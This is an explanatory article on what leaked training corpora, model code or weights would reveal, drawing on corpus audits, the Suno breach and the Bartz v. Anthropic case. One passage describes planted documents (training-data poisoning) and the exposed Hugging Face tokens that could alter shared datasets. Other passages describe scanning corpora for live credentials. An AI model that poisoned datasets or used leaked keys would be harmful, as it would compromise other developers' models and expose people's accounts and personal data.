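# What a leak of a language model's training corpus or internals would be worth, and whether training data can be recovered from the weights

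## What are a language model's corpus, source code and weights?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given some text, it computes how probable each possible continuation is. Repeatedly picking a continuation and adding it to the text produces a chatbot's answer or a page of code. Developers use software (the source code) to train the model on a very large body of text (the corpus). The result is a set of files full of numbers (the weights). A thief, a disgruntled employee or a misconfigured server could leak any one of the three without the others.

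Olmo 3 is the easiest language model to follow from raw web pages to finished product, because its developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, describes nearly everything about how it was made. Companies that sell access to their models tend to disclose much less.

### From web pages to a corpus

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of the web by Common Crawl, a public archive. They filtered out pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages that a language classifier did not recognize as English. This left 38.8 billion documents, a reduction of 84.6 percent.

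Most of the remaining documents were copies. The team first removed exact duplicates, which left 12.8 billion documents. A second pass removed near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different headers, and left 9.8 billion. A third removed boilerplate within documents by deleting repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one copy of each. The final web pool had 9.7 billion documents. The team then added text from academic PDFs, code from GitHub, mathematical web pages, research papers and Wikipedia. Before adding the PDFs, it removed those that exposed private details and that nobody meant to publish, such as bank statements.

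Developers next choose the proportions of each kind of data, called the data mixture. The Olmo team trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each one did on a set of tasks. They then fitted a statistical model to the results and used it to find the mixture with the best predicted score. The final mix has 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), of which web pages make up 76.1 percent, academic PDFs 13.6 percent, code 6.9 percent and Wikipedia 0.04 percent. The team also dropped poor material and repeated good material. The best web pages could appear up to seven times, and 137 billion tokens of code in the pool became 409 billion in the mix.

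So a pre-training corpus is very different from "the internet". Roughly one in eighty of the web documents that the Olmo team started with contributed to the final mix. Models can also write some of the text in a corpus. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used other models to generate about 10 trillion tokens of pre-training text for its own family of models, described in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

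### Tokens, loss and the gradient step

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are single tokens, and rarer ones are split into several. English text averages about four characters per token, and Olmo's web pool averages roughly 4.5 bytes. The average depends on the tokenizer, so token counts from different developers are only loosely comparable. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens, counted with its model's own tokenizer, and calculates that any of the other tokenizers it compared would split the same text into more than 15 trillion.

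Pre-training is the stage in which, as Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, define it, a model learns to predict the next token in a corpus of unstructured text. The measure of success is the loss, the average number of bits the model still needs to identify the token that really comes next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $p$ is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of one half after "The capital of France is", and the text continues with "Paris", the loss on that token is one bit. At a probability of one eighth, the loss would be three bits. A model that gave equal probability to all 250,624 tokens in K2-Horizon's vocabulary would have a loss of about 17.9 bits on every token.

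Because tokenizers differ, developers who compare models often divide the total by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. Ettinger and colleagues used these bits-per-byte scores to choose their data mixture, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses them in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) to compare its models on text held back from training.

The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine those probabilities. They start out random. Training changes them in small steps, and the simplest form of one step is

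$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $\nabla L$, the gradient, lists for every single weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Take one weight that stands at 0.5, with a slope of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.001. Raising it would raise the loss, so the step lowers it, to 0.4998. The same calculation runs for all the other weights at once.

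In practice, each step averages over a large batch of text. For the largest K2-Horizon model, pre-training took 450,000 steps with batches of 33.6 million tokens, or 15.1 trillion tokens in total. The optimizer, the routine that applies the updates, also smooths the slopes over recent steps, rescales them for each weight and shrinks the weights slightly. Each batch changes every weight by a tiny amount. No step stores a sentence, and the weights retain information about a particular text only because that information helped to predict that text or others like it.

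### From predictor to product

After pre-training, a model can only reliably continue text, so it may well respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Many developers then train the model further on better text, a stage known as midtraining. Olmo 3 was midtrained on another 100 billion tokens, with a heavy share of mathematics, code and question-answering. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior with smaller, more deliberately chosen datasets.

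Olmo's post-training has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers, many with long written reasoning. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers and shifts the model toward the better one in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Some of this material comes from people hired to produce it. Willison (2023), in *It's infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input*, quotes OpenAI's account of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which human labelers wrote demonstrations and ranked the model's outputs. Post-training uses less data than pre-training, but the amount can still be large. The flagship K2-Horizon model went through 330 billion tokens of fine-tuning examples, about 2 percent of its pre-training count.

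In the last step, deployment, the developer loads the weights onto servers and builds an application around them. The running chatbot does not use its training corpus, which can be stored elsewhere or could, in principle, have been deleted.

### Four kinds of source code

Software is involved at every point in this sequence, and "the source code of a model" can mean any of four bodies of it.

**Data-pipeline code** collects, filters, deduplicates and mixes the corpus. A reader can learn from it which sources the developer chose, the thresholds it set and the proportions in which it mixed the material. The code doesn't contain the text itself, but a reader with access to the same public sources could rebuild a good part of the corpus. The Allen Institute publishes its deduplication tool and its mixing recipes. The K2 Team releases the programs that generated its midtraining and post-training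 data and leaves users to rerun them.

**Training code** carries out the gradient steps across hundreds or thousands of chips. It comes with settings for the batch size, the learning rate and the schedule on which both change. It also records fixes that the engineers found by trial and error. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the loss of DeepSeek's large models sometimes jumped suddenly during training, and that the jumps came back even after the engineers restored an earlier state of the weights. Two changes helped. One was using a slightly older copy of the weights to choose which part of the network handles each token, and the other was capping certain internal values. The engineers say they do not fully understand why these changes work. The older copy is used only during training, so the finished model would show no sign of it.

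**Inference code** runs the finished weights. It has to describe the architecture, meaning which numbers multiply which and in what order, because the weights are useless without that description. It also shows how the developer keeps the cost of serving down. DeepSeek, for example, stores intermediate results on disk so that it doesn't have to recompute them for requests that begin the same way. Much of this becomes public whenever the weights do. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reconstructs the model's 93-layer design, including the type of each layer, from its configuration file.

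**Product code** is the application around the model, including the instructions it adds to a user's message, the tools it lets the model operate, the permission checks and the billing. For example, DeepSeek's report says that when a user selects the highest reasoning effort, the system puts a paragraph beginning "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" before the conversation. Product code can reveal a good deal about how a company gets useful behavior out of its model, but it doesn't have to contain any training text, training settings or weights. A headline about leaked "source code" is therefore not very informative unless it is clear which of the four leaked.

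### What open-weight developers publish

Vanguard's *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and customize, from closed models such as Claude or ChatGPT. Newspapers also call open-weight models "open-source", which blurs the difference between releasing a model's weights and releasing its source code or corpus. The table shows what the developers of three open-weight models have made public.

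| | Olmo 3 32B | K2-Horizon, largest model | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 billion | 379 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Pre-training tokens | 5.5 trillion | 15.1 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Weights | Public, with checkpoints from along the way | Public, with checkpoints from along the way | Public |
| Pre-training corpus | Public | Public | Not public; broad categories only |
| Post-training data | Public | Programs to regenerate it | Not public; methods described |
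| Code | Data, training and evaluation | Data, training, evaluation and inference | Inference; training settings described in prose |
| Source | Ettinger and colleagues | *K2-Horizon* | *DeepSeek-V4* |

(A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. For any one token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, because it sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks.)

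DeepSeek gave away the weights of V4 Pro, a model that was expensive to train, and explained in detail how it trained the model, but it kept the training text to itself. The download page lists dozens of weight files, most of them 13.9 gigabytes each, and folders for inference and for encoding messages, but no folder of training text or training code. The model has a permissive MIT License, and AMD's *DeepSeek V4 Pro MXFP4* (2026), a compressed version, is released under the same license. The technical report gives the peak learning rate and the largest batch, 94.4 million tokens. It describes the corpus by its size and a short list of ingredients: mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories".

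DeepSeek does not explain why. Kandpal and colleagues point to one reason that applies across the industry: most of the web is under copyright. Rights holders have sued model developers over sums that could reach billions of dollars, and publishing a corpus shows them exactly what is in it. The Pile, an earlier public corpus, drew takedown notices. Kandpal and colleagues instead assembled eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and published all of it, along with the code that prepared it. The two 7-billion-parameter models they trained on it performed about as well as models of the same size and training budget that used unlicensed text, but they were trained on only one and two trillion tokens, far below DeepSeek's 33 trillion. Nvidia, by contrast, says it publishes training data with its Nemotron 3 models, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Herald, *Nvidia unveils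 open-source AI models*. Developers of closed models used to be even more secretive. Willison complained in June 2023 that the builders of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude would not tell the public what was in their training data at all.

DeepSeek's release also shows why two questions should be kept separate. The first is what a leak of each thing would be worth, which depends on who gets it and what they already have. A competitor, a copyright lawyer and a security researcher would want different files. The second is whether someone who has the weights already has the corpus in some scrambled form. If so, DeepSeek has in effect published its 33 trillion tokens, and anyone who stole a closed model's weights would also get its training text. If not, a leaked corpus would still reveal something new about a model that everybody can download. File sizes give a first hint that the weights are too small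 to hold the whole corpus. The largest K2-Horizon model takes up 758 gigabytes, while its 15.1 trillion training tokens, at four characters each, would fill about 60 terabytes. But text compresses well, and only measurement can tell how much of it the weights hold.

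## What would a leaked corpus reveal that leaked source code would not?

A leaked corpus would mainly reveal specific items, such as a particular novel, a woman's phone number or a password that still opens an account. Because code processes millions of documents at a time, someone who reads it can learn where the text came from, how much there was and which rules it had to pass, but seldom anything about a single document. The table lists nine things an outsider might want to know. Its last column assumes that the pipeline code and the training code leaked together.

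| | In the corpus | In the source code |
|---|---|---|
| The texts themselves | Yes | No, only the names or addresses of sources |
| How the developer obtained them | Sometimes, from file names and web addresses | Yes |
| Data mixture | Yes, if the final mix leaked | Yes, if the settings leaked too |
| Filters | Only by comparison with unfiltered text | Yes, with exact thresholds |
| Personal data and live credentials | Yes | Mostly just the company's own credentials |
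| Test questions that got into training | Yes | Only whether the developer tried to remove them |
| Planted documents | Yes, but they are hard to recognize | No |
| Architecture | No | Yes |
| Training settings | Barely | Yes |

What a leaked corpus would reveal also depends on which copy leaked. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, handled books. Anthropic kept the original files in a central library. Its engineers copied chosen books into a training set, removed headers, footers and page numbers, and converted the cleaned text into tokens with the company's own dictionary.

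Somebody who stole the library would get the text with its file names and formats, but also many books that never went into any model. The tokenized set would contain exactly what the model trained on, stored as long lists of numbers that are hard to read without the dictionary that maps them to text. It might also lack clues to where each book came from, because after cleaning, a novel that Anthropic bought and scanned may look the same as a copy from a pirate site.

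Which copy of the corpus leaks also affects what it reveals about the mixture. The Olmo team repeated much of its code during training, so counting the code tokens in its pool would have given only a third of the number the model trained on. The pipeline settings would have given the right figure directly, and researchers can also estimate a mixture from a released model.

Filters are harder to infer from a corpus, because only someone who knows what was there before can notice what is missing. With Olmo's corpus and the same Common Crawl snapshots, a patient analyst could work out roughly which pages the team had removed, but often couldn't tell whether a page was removed because of its length, its symbols or a near-copy on another site. A corpus reveals even less about architecture and training settings. If a document occurs seven times in the final mix, the developer presumably rated it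 highly, and the order of the files may show what the model saw last, but the number of layers and the learning rate have no effect on the text.

### What auditors have found in public corpora

Outsiders cannot inspect a closed corpus, so the best guide to what it might contain is a public corpus that someone has searched. Credentials are the easiest thing to search for because a program can test whether they work.

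For *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, Leon (2025) scanned the December 2024 archive of Common Crawl, which holds 400 terabytes of compressed data from 2.67 billion web pages. Leon works at Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, an open-source program for finding passwords and API keys (strings that let one program use another's service). Twenty servers downloaded the archive's 90,000 files, split them into records and ran TruffleHog on the contents. The program tried each candidate on the service it belonged to and kept only those the service accepted.

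It found 11,908 live secrets on 2.76 million pages. Of these, 63 percent appeared on more than one page, and a single WalkScore key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Nearly 1,500 were keys for Mailchimp, an email marketing service. Web developers had written these into the public code of their pages when they should have kept them on a server.

The title overstates what the scan found. Leon searched a public archive that DeepSeek and many others use, and nobody outside DeepSeek has seen which parts of it DeepSeek kept. Developers may discard most of a crawl before training, as the Olmo team did, so a finished corpus could contain far fewer secrets than the raw archive.

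A later scan by the same company shows that many of them survive. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes a search of all the public datasets on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets. The search covered about 815,000 datasets, finished without errors on some 670,000, and found 221,303 different live credentials in 6,003 datasets. The Dolma family of corpora, which the Allen Institute built for its Olmo models, contained 28,110. The Allen Institute filters its text carefully and publishes its methods, and there is no obvious reason to expect a closed corpus made from the same web pages to be much cleaner.

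Secrets also get into training data through conversations with chatbots. Somebody pasted a key for Infura, a blockchain service, into a ChatGPT conversation. The key ended up in WildChat, a public collection of such conversations, and by the time of the scan it was in 1,131 datasets. A company that trains on its users' chats could collect keys in the same way, but no outside scanner could find them.

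Personal data is much more common than live keys, although how common depends on the definition. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Investigating How Pre-training Data Leakage Affects Models’ Reproduction and Detection Capabilities*, measured it in the training corpora of six open model families. The corpora ranged from 800 to 5,300 gigabytes, and the one for Meta's LLaMA was a public reconstruction. They searched for 20 kinds of identifier, including email addresses, phone numbers and bank card numbers, and ran a program that recognizes people's names. Texts with at least one hit made up 75.1 percent of the data on average, from 66.7 percent for OLMo to 80.3 percent for Google's T5.

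A text is included in that count if it contains even one name, including a pen name, so a news story that mentions a president counts the same as a page with someone's home address. The figure shows how hard it would be to publish a web corpus with no people in it, but it is a poor measure of how many people would be harmed.

To estimate how much of the data was copyrighted, Kaneko and Baldwin ran automated searches for exact matches on Google Books, Google News and Google Scholar, leaving out texts shorter than 50 words. They found that 19.0 percent of the data matched. This rough figure could be too high, because Google Books also lists works that are out of copyright and many papers on Google Scholar carry licenses that allow reuse. It could also be too low, because an exact-match search would miss a pirated book with a few scanning errors.

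Kaneko and Baldwin also looked for questions from benchmarks, the sets of questions with known answers that developers use to measure models. Training on the answers inflates a model's score. They collected about 200,000 items from the test and development sets of the 128 most downloaded benchmarks on Hugging Face, and about 0.1 percent of the data matched one of these. In a corpus of 5,300 gigabytes, that is about five gigabytes, and reworded questions would not show up. If a closed developer's pipeline code leaked, it would show whether there was a step to remove benchmark questions, while the corpus would show which questions got past that step and so which of the model's published scores to distrust.

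Some of the material in public corpora should not have been on the web. Kaneko and Baldwin cite a Washington Post investigation that found pirated e-books and voter lists in C4, the 800 gigabytes of web text used to train T5. C4's makers had filtered it for inappropriate content, duplicates and language, but none of those filters checks whether a text is lawful. A pirated novel in English with nothing offensive in it would get through, and removing duplicates would still leave one copy.

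The audits report least about planted documents, which are texts that someone puts where a developer will collect them, hoping to change how the resulting model behaves. Ayrey found 787 live access tokens for Hugging Face, 237 of which could be used to change files. Anyone who found one of those 237 could have altered a dataset that other people train on, though Ayrey doesn't report that anybody did. The pipeline's source code wouldn't help anyone find a planted document, since the pipeline would treat it like any other. A leaked corpus would contain the document, but an auditor would have to pick it out from billions of others without knowing what it looked like. The person who planted it could find it much more easily, and so confirm that it had made it into the corpus.

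### The Suno breach

Suno is a company whose models generate songs from written requests. The code it used to collect, filter and count its training material has leaked. Developers of language models have to do much the same work.

In November 2025 a hacker who goes by ellie.191 got into Suno with the help of Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals logins for GitHub and cloud services from the computers of software developers. The hacker took source code and customer records and later shared material with a news site. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* appeared in July 2026. It describes code that seems to date from 2023 and 2024. The material included no library of songs, but the engineers had kept notes in the comments. One comment lists the sources from which a dataset would draw and adds that "non-music will be filtered out". A file on YouTube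 Music records 2,013,545 clips. Another gives the size of each dataset in hours:

| Dataset, as named in the code | Hours of audio |
|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | 152,162 |
| youtube_music | 113,879 |
| pond5_music | 62,117 |
| imslp | 19,514 |
| genius_hq | 17,615 |
| deezer | 12,287 |
| jamendo | 3,726 |
| free sound | 410 |
| musescore_lyrics | 103 |

Pond5 is a library of stock music, and IMSLP is the International Music Score Library Project. The hours add up to more than 43 years of audio if none of the datasets overlap. About 70 percent comes from the two datasets whose names suggest YouTube Music. An outsider can estimate the rough proportions of Suno's early collection without hearing any of it, though the comments don't show how much of each dataset went into a particular model.

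Other parts of the code show how Suno gathered audio. According to Music Business Worldwide, a trade publication, Suno searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, apparently to get clean vocals, and sent its requests through proxies from Bright Data. It also used a podcast index to list some 420,000 shows, each with at least five half-hour episodes, and tried to download about a million hours of them.

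If the 113,879 hours cover the same two million clips, the clips averaged about 3.4 minutes, so most were probably whole songs. Jamendo, a platform that licenses music, had sued Suno two weeks before the hack became public, alleging that Suno trained on a dataset of roughly 55,600 tracks that Jamendo offered only for non-commercial academic use. The 3,726 hours in the leaked comment would be about four minutes for each of those tracks, which fits Jamendo's claim well but doesn't prove which tracks Suno had.

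Suno replied that the hacker had mostly obtained old code that the company no longer used, and that its public filings had already acknowledged training on publicly available music files from third-party websites. Both statements are largely fair. 404 Media's *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained on ‘Essentially All Music’* had reported on a court filing in which Suno put the total at "tens of millions of recordings". At three minutes a track, the leaked tallies come to fewer than eight million tracks, so they cover only part of what Suno had already admitted.

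The record companies suing Suno also knew before the hack that it had downloaded audio from YouTube. Suno told them so in May 2025 and said it had used open-source tools, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*.

For the public, however, the code supplied details that the filing had left vague. Suno's first answer to the lawsuit, in August 2024, did not name any source. It said that Suno had gathered music while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". The leaked code lists Deezer and Pond5, and Music Business Worldwide points out that both require payment for access. This does not prove that Suno got around a paywall, because 404 Media could not tell from the files how Suno took music from any platform other than YouTube. But the question came up only because the code names the platforms. The audio alone might never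 have raised it, since the same recording is often available on several services.

Suno's claim that the breach had compromised "no sensitive personal information" was weaker. Have I Been Pwned's *Suno* (2026), an entry in a public register of data breaches, counts more than 55 million email addresses and tens of thousands of payment records with names, physical addresses and purchase amounts. Although the leak was described as one of source code, it most exposed Suno's customers, whose details had nothing to do with training.

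### What the record labels could learn only from the training data

No musician could learn from the leaked code whether a given song was in the training set. During the lawsuit, the record companies instead used Audible Magic, a service that recognizes recordings by their acoustic fingerprint, to identify 61,026 of their recordings in Suno's training data.

The suit by Universal Music Group and Sony Music covered 560 recordings. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed, so Suno could have owed at most $84 million. The additional recordings would have raised that maximum to more than $9 billion.

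Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that in August 2026 the judge let the labels add a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. He refused to let them add the 61,026 recordings, because doing so would complicate and delay a case mainly about fair use (the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent). He noted that the labels could file another suit.

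They did so in September, over 60,202 recordings. The labels say they found "millions" of copyrighted songs in the training data (Muyskens, 2026, *Universal, Sony Expand IP Battle With AI Music Startup*). In its October reply, Suno again admits the YouTube downloads and the tool it used, denies that they were unlawful, and pleads fair use (summarized in *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit*, 2026). At the end of October, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until key rulings in the first (Muyskens, 2026, *AI Music Startup Wants Labels' Second IP Suit Paused*).

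To show that Suno got around YouTube's protection, the labels need to know which tool it ran and how that tool works, and they would most likely find this in the pipeline code. To establish damages for copying, they need the training data or a list of its contents, because damages depend on how many protected works Suno copied and who owns them.

The second suit, over Suno's newer v6 models, also raises a problem that access to a corpus might not solve. Suno says it trained these models on licensed music, its users' creations and preferences, and its team's accumulated experience. According to Engadget's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, the labels argue that this amounts to training on the output of older models that had learned from their recordings. If they are right, an acoustic fingerprint search of the v6 corpus could find no matches, and the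 link to the labels' music would be in the earlier models' corpora.

### What came out in Bartz v. Anthropic

The fullest public account of how a language model developer acquired its books came from a lawsuit, not a leak. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and the judge's order of June 2025 draws on the company's internal documents and on testimony. The judge was ruling on a motion by Anthropic and so had to rely on undisputed facts or on inferences that favored the authors.

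According to the court, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in January or February 2021. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror, another pirate library. The judge found that Anthropic knew in each case that the books were pirated. It also downloaded catalogs of the two larger collections, with titles, authors and ISBNs.

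Anthropic later became uneasy about pirated books for legal reasons, but it kept its copies. In February 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world". He wrote to major publishers about licenses but let the talks lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

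The judge held that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had paid for, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic therefore got into trouble for how it had acquired some of its books. This was plain from file names, download records and emails, but might not have been visible in a cleaned and tokenized training set.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. AP (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of them. The order's figure of seven million counts copies, and the order found five copies of one Bartz novel. Some authors and publishers left the settlement and are suing separately, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of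 copyright lawsuit*.

Soon after the settlement, the record labels added the accusation about YouTube downloads to their case against Suno, and Music Business Worldwide directly linked the new accusation to the settlement. Udio, a rival of Suno's, has since made the same admission about YouTube in its own case, according to Loudest's *Udio Admits Using YouTube Audio For AI Training Amid Sony Music Lawsuit*.

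Litigation has limits as a source, however. The order lists where Anthropic's books came from, but not the proportions in which the company mixed them. Anthropic produced a spreadsheet showing the composition of several data mixes, then took it back in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing about it when the judge ruled. He held the gaps in the record against the company. The blog AI Musicpreneur reports that Suno asked the court to seal the total number of audio files in its training data, though not the names of the recordings. Anyone with a leaked final mix could count its contents, and a leak would not be subject to such requests.

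### Who would want the disclosure, and whom it would hurt

Rights holders have the most money at stake, and they need to know which titles a corpus contains. Universal and Sony could afford to find out through the courts, but a small label or a single novelist usually can't. The Atlantic has tried to fill this gap by documenting the works in AI training sets. After its investigation of music, record label owner Vince Valholla said he had found more than 100 songs from his catalog, according to *20 Million Songs Exposed in AI Training Data*. He also said that artists and labels had no way to fight back until the major labels' lawsuits were over. A leaked corpus would help small owners like him more than it would help Universal, but it would show only that a work was included. A court would still have to decide whether the use was lawful.

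A regulator could use either kind of leak to check a company's declarations. Suno, for example, says it filed the training-data disclosure that California law requires. Leaked pipeline code would be enough to check a statement about sources, as the argument over paywalls shows, but the regulator would have to search the corpus itself to find out whether it contains medical records or voter lists.

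Researchers would value a corpus for a similar reason. Kaneko and Baldwin had to limit their study to open models because the developers of ChatGPT and Claude do not disclose what is in their training data. With a closed corpus, researchers could check whether a model's training data included the benchmark questions it was tested on, or trace a strange answer to the page it came from. Rival developers would have commercial reasons to read it.

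The people whose details are in a corpus also have a strong interest in knowing that, but publishing it could hurt them badly. TruffleHog is free, and a thief can run it on a leaked corpus as easily as Leon did on Common Crawl. The damage can spread well beyond the people named in the text. Ayrey reports that one of the keys in the Hugging Face scan gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information, which he estimates covered about 3.7 percent of the world's population. Canceling a leaked key makes every copy of it harmless, but there is no equivalent remedy for a leaked home address or medical history.

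Warning people that their keys have leaked is slow. Leon decided against writing to about 12,000 website owners, most of whom would not have known what a leaked key was, and instead contacted the companies that had issued the keys. Together they canceled or replaced several thousand. Truffle Security could do this because it found the keys before it drew attention to them, and it has never published them. If someone posted a closed corpus online, nobody would have that head start. Nobody could take the corpus back either, since 44 percent of the live keys in the Hugging Face scan were already in more than one dataset.

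A leaked corpus would also hurt authors by making their books free to download. If Anthropic's collection had leaked, the public would have learned which books were in it and gained another place to download seven million of them. Rights holders can find out which of their works are in a corpus without it becoming public. In their lawsuit against Suno, Universal and Sony got their list of 61,026 recordings by matching audio fingerprints, and Suno's training files stayed private.

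## How much would a competitor gain from the corpus, the code or the weights?

A competitor that obtains a model's weights needs only hardware to run them. With the corpus alone, it would still have to train a model, and with the code alone, it would have to find both data and computing power. The weights are therefore the quickest to use, but they also go out of date first, because a better model usually appears within months. A good dataset or training method can be reused in later models.

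A common rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters that process each token, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. For Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, $C$ is about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$. Nvidia's H100 chip performs perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, so a competitor with Olmo's corpus would need about 730,000 hours of chip time, which would cost about $1.5 million at $2 an hour. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives 6.7 million hours and about $13 million. These rough figures cover a single run without failures and leave out experiments, post-training and salaries. Olmo's finished weights, at two bytes per parameter, take up 64 gigabytes and fit on one H100.

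| What leaked | What the recipient still needs | Who gains most | What destroys its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Training code and a full training run | Developers with plenty of chips but poor data | An equally good public corpus |
| Pipeline and training code | Data, chips and engineers who can adapt the code | Developers with the largest clusters | Publication of the same methods |
| Weights | Hardware to run them | Anyone without a comparable model | A better model that anyone can download |

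### What better data is worth

James Betker made the best-known case for the corpus in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023), a short essay he wrote while working at OpenAI. He had trained many generative models and noticed that different designs behaved nearly the same if they learned from the same data and had enough weights and training. Image generators that worked on quite different principles produced the same pictures. He concluded that a model's behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", rather than by its architecture or training settings.

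Betker's observation depends on a model having enough weights and enough training. It describes where a model ends up with unlimited compute, but not how much compute it takes to get there. A competitor's compute is always limited, so it is more useful to know how much compute a better corpus would save.

Researchers measure this with a compute multiplier. They fix the architecture, the size of the model and the training code, and change only the corpus. They train some models on the old corpus and some on the new one, and give all of them the same tests. If $C_{\text{old}}(s)$ is the compute it takes to reach a score $s$ with the old corpus, and $C_{\text{new}}(s)$ is the compute it takes with the new one, then the multiplier is

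$$M(s) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(s)}{C_{\text{new}}(s)}$$

Suppose a model answers half the test questions correctly after training on 200 billion tokens of the old corpus, and the same model reaches that score after 50 billion tokens of the new one. Each token takes the same compute to process, so the multiplier is four. For a developer using the old corpus, switching to the new one is as good as having a cluster four times the size. The tests must be the same for both corpora, because a model trained on repetitive text has a low loss on that text without being more useful. The multiplier applies only to that score, model size and old corpus.

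Li, Fang and colleagues turned this experiment into a public competition in *DataComp-LM* (2024). They supplied 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and fixed training recipes for models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters, so entrants could change only the text. The best filter was a small classifier that preferred pages resembling good answers to questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens did about as well across 53 tasks as Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 6.6 times less compute. This comparison isolates the effect of the text less well than those within the competition, because Meta used a different tokenizer and recipe. Meta also deliberately trained its small model for much longer than was efficient, since a small model takes less compute to run afterwards.

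More recent gains have come from rewriting web text as well as selecting it. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reported in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that training on its synthetic text was up to 7.7 times faster than training on open web data, and up to 2.7 times faster than training on Nemotron-Synth, a public synthetic dataset from Nvidia. Both figures are best cases, and the company has a commercial interest in them. A stolen corpus would save a rival less as public data improves. At these speedups, a rival still using plain web text would save about 87 percent of its training compute by switching to such a corpus, while one already using Nvidia's data would save about 63 percent.

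Post-training data can have a large effect in much smaller amounts. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* includes a measurement published in September 2026 by Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to write training material. Mercor trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an existing model with 397 billion parameters, on 1,928 tasks prepared by its specialists. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the share that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent, or by about 54 tasks. Mercor reported the result itself, and the test tasks, which it also supplied, may closely resemble the training tasks. The gain can't be expressed as a compute multiplier, because nobody measured how much extra pre-training would have produced the same improvement.

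### Why a web crawl is cheap and commissioned data is not

A stolen corpus is worth no more to a competitor than the cost of building an equivalent one. For a raw web crawl, that cost is little more than storage and bandwidth, because Common Crawl gives its archive away. Meta did not publish the corpus for its first LLaMA model, but its paper listed the public sources and how much data came from each. Within two months, the company Together and its partners had used that description to build RedPajama, a public imitation with 1.2 trillion tokens, so the original files would have saved them some weeks of work.

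A leaked corpus is worth more if its owner has already removed the bad pages, and still more if it contains text that a rival cannot download, such as licensed books. A company that stole Anthropic's scans of millions of printed books would not have to buy and scan them itself, but it would have no license and could well be sued. At an assumed computing cost of 50 cents per million tokens, regenerating the 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text that the K2 Team produced would cost $5 million, and a rival would first have to work out what to ask for.

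Companies have offered millions of dollars for private records that web crawlers can't reach. Micro1, a competitor of Mercor, offered $12.5 million for part of the operating data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, and Google offered $10 million, according to Ámbito's *Ali Ansari y Micro1*. Báo Mới's *Chàng trai Mỹ gốc Iran sở hữu startup AI 4 tỷ USD* adds that Micro1 bid after Google had already won, and that the bankruptcy court had not yet decided who would get the data. Developers can use a defunct company's emails and Slack messages to build a simulated workplace where a model practices office tasks.

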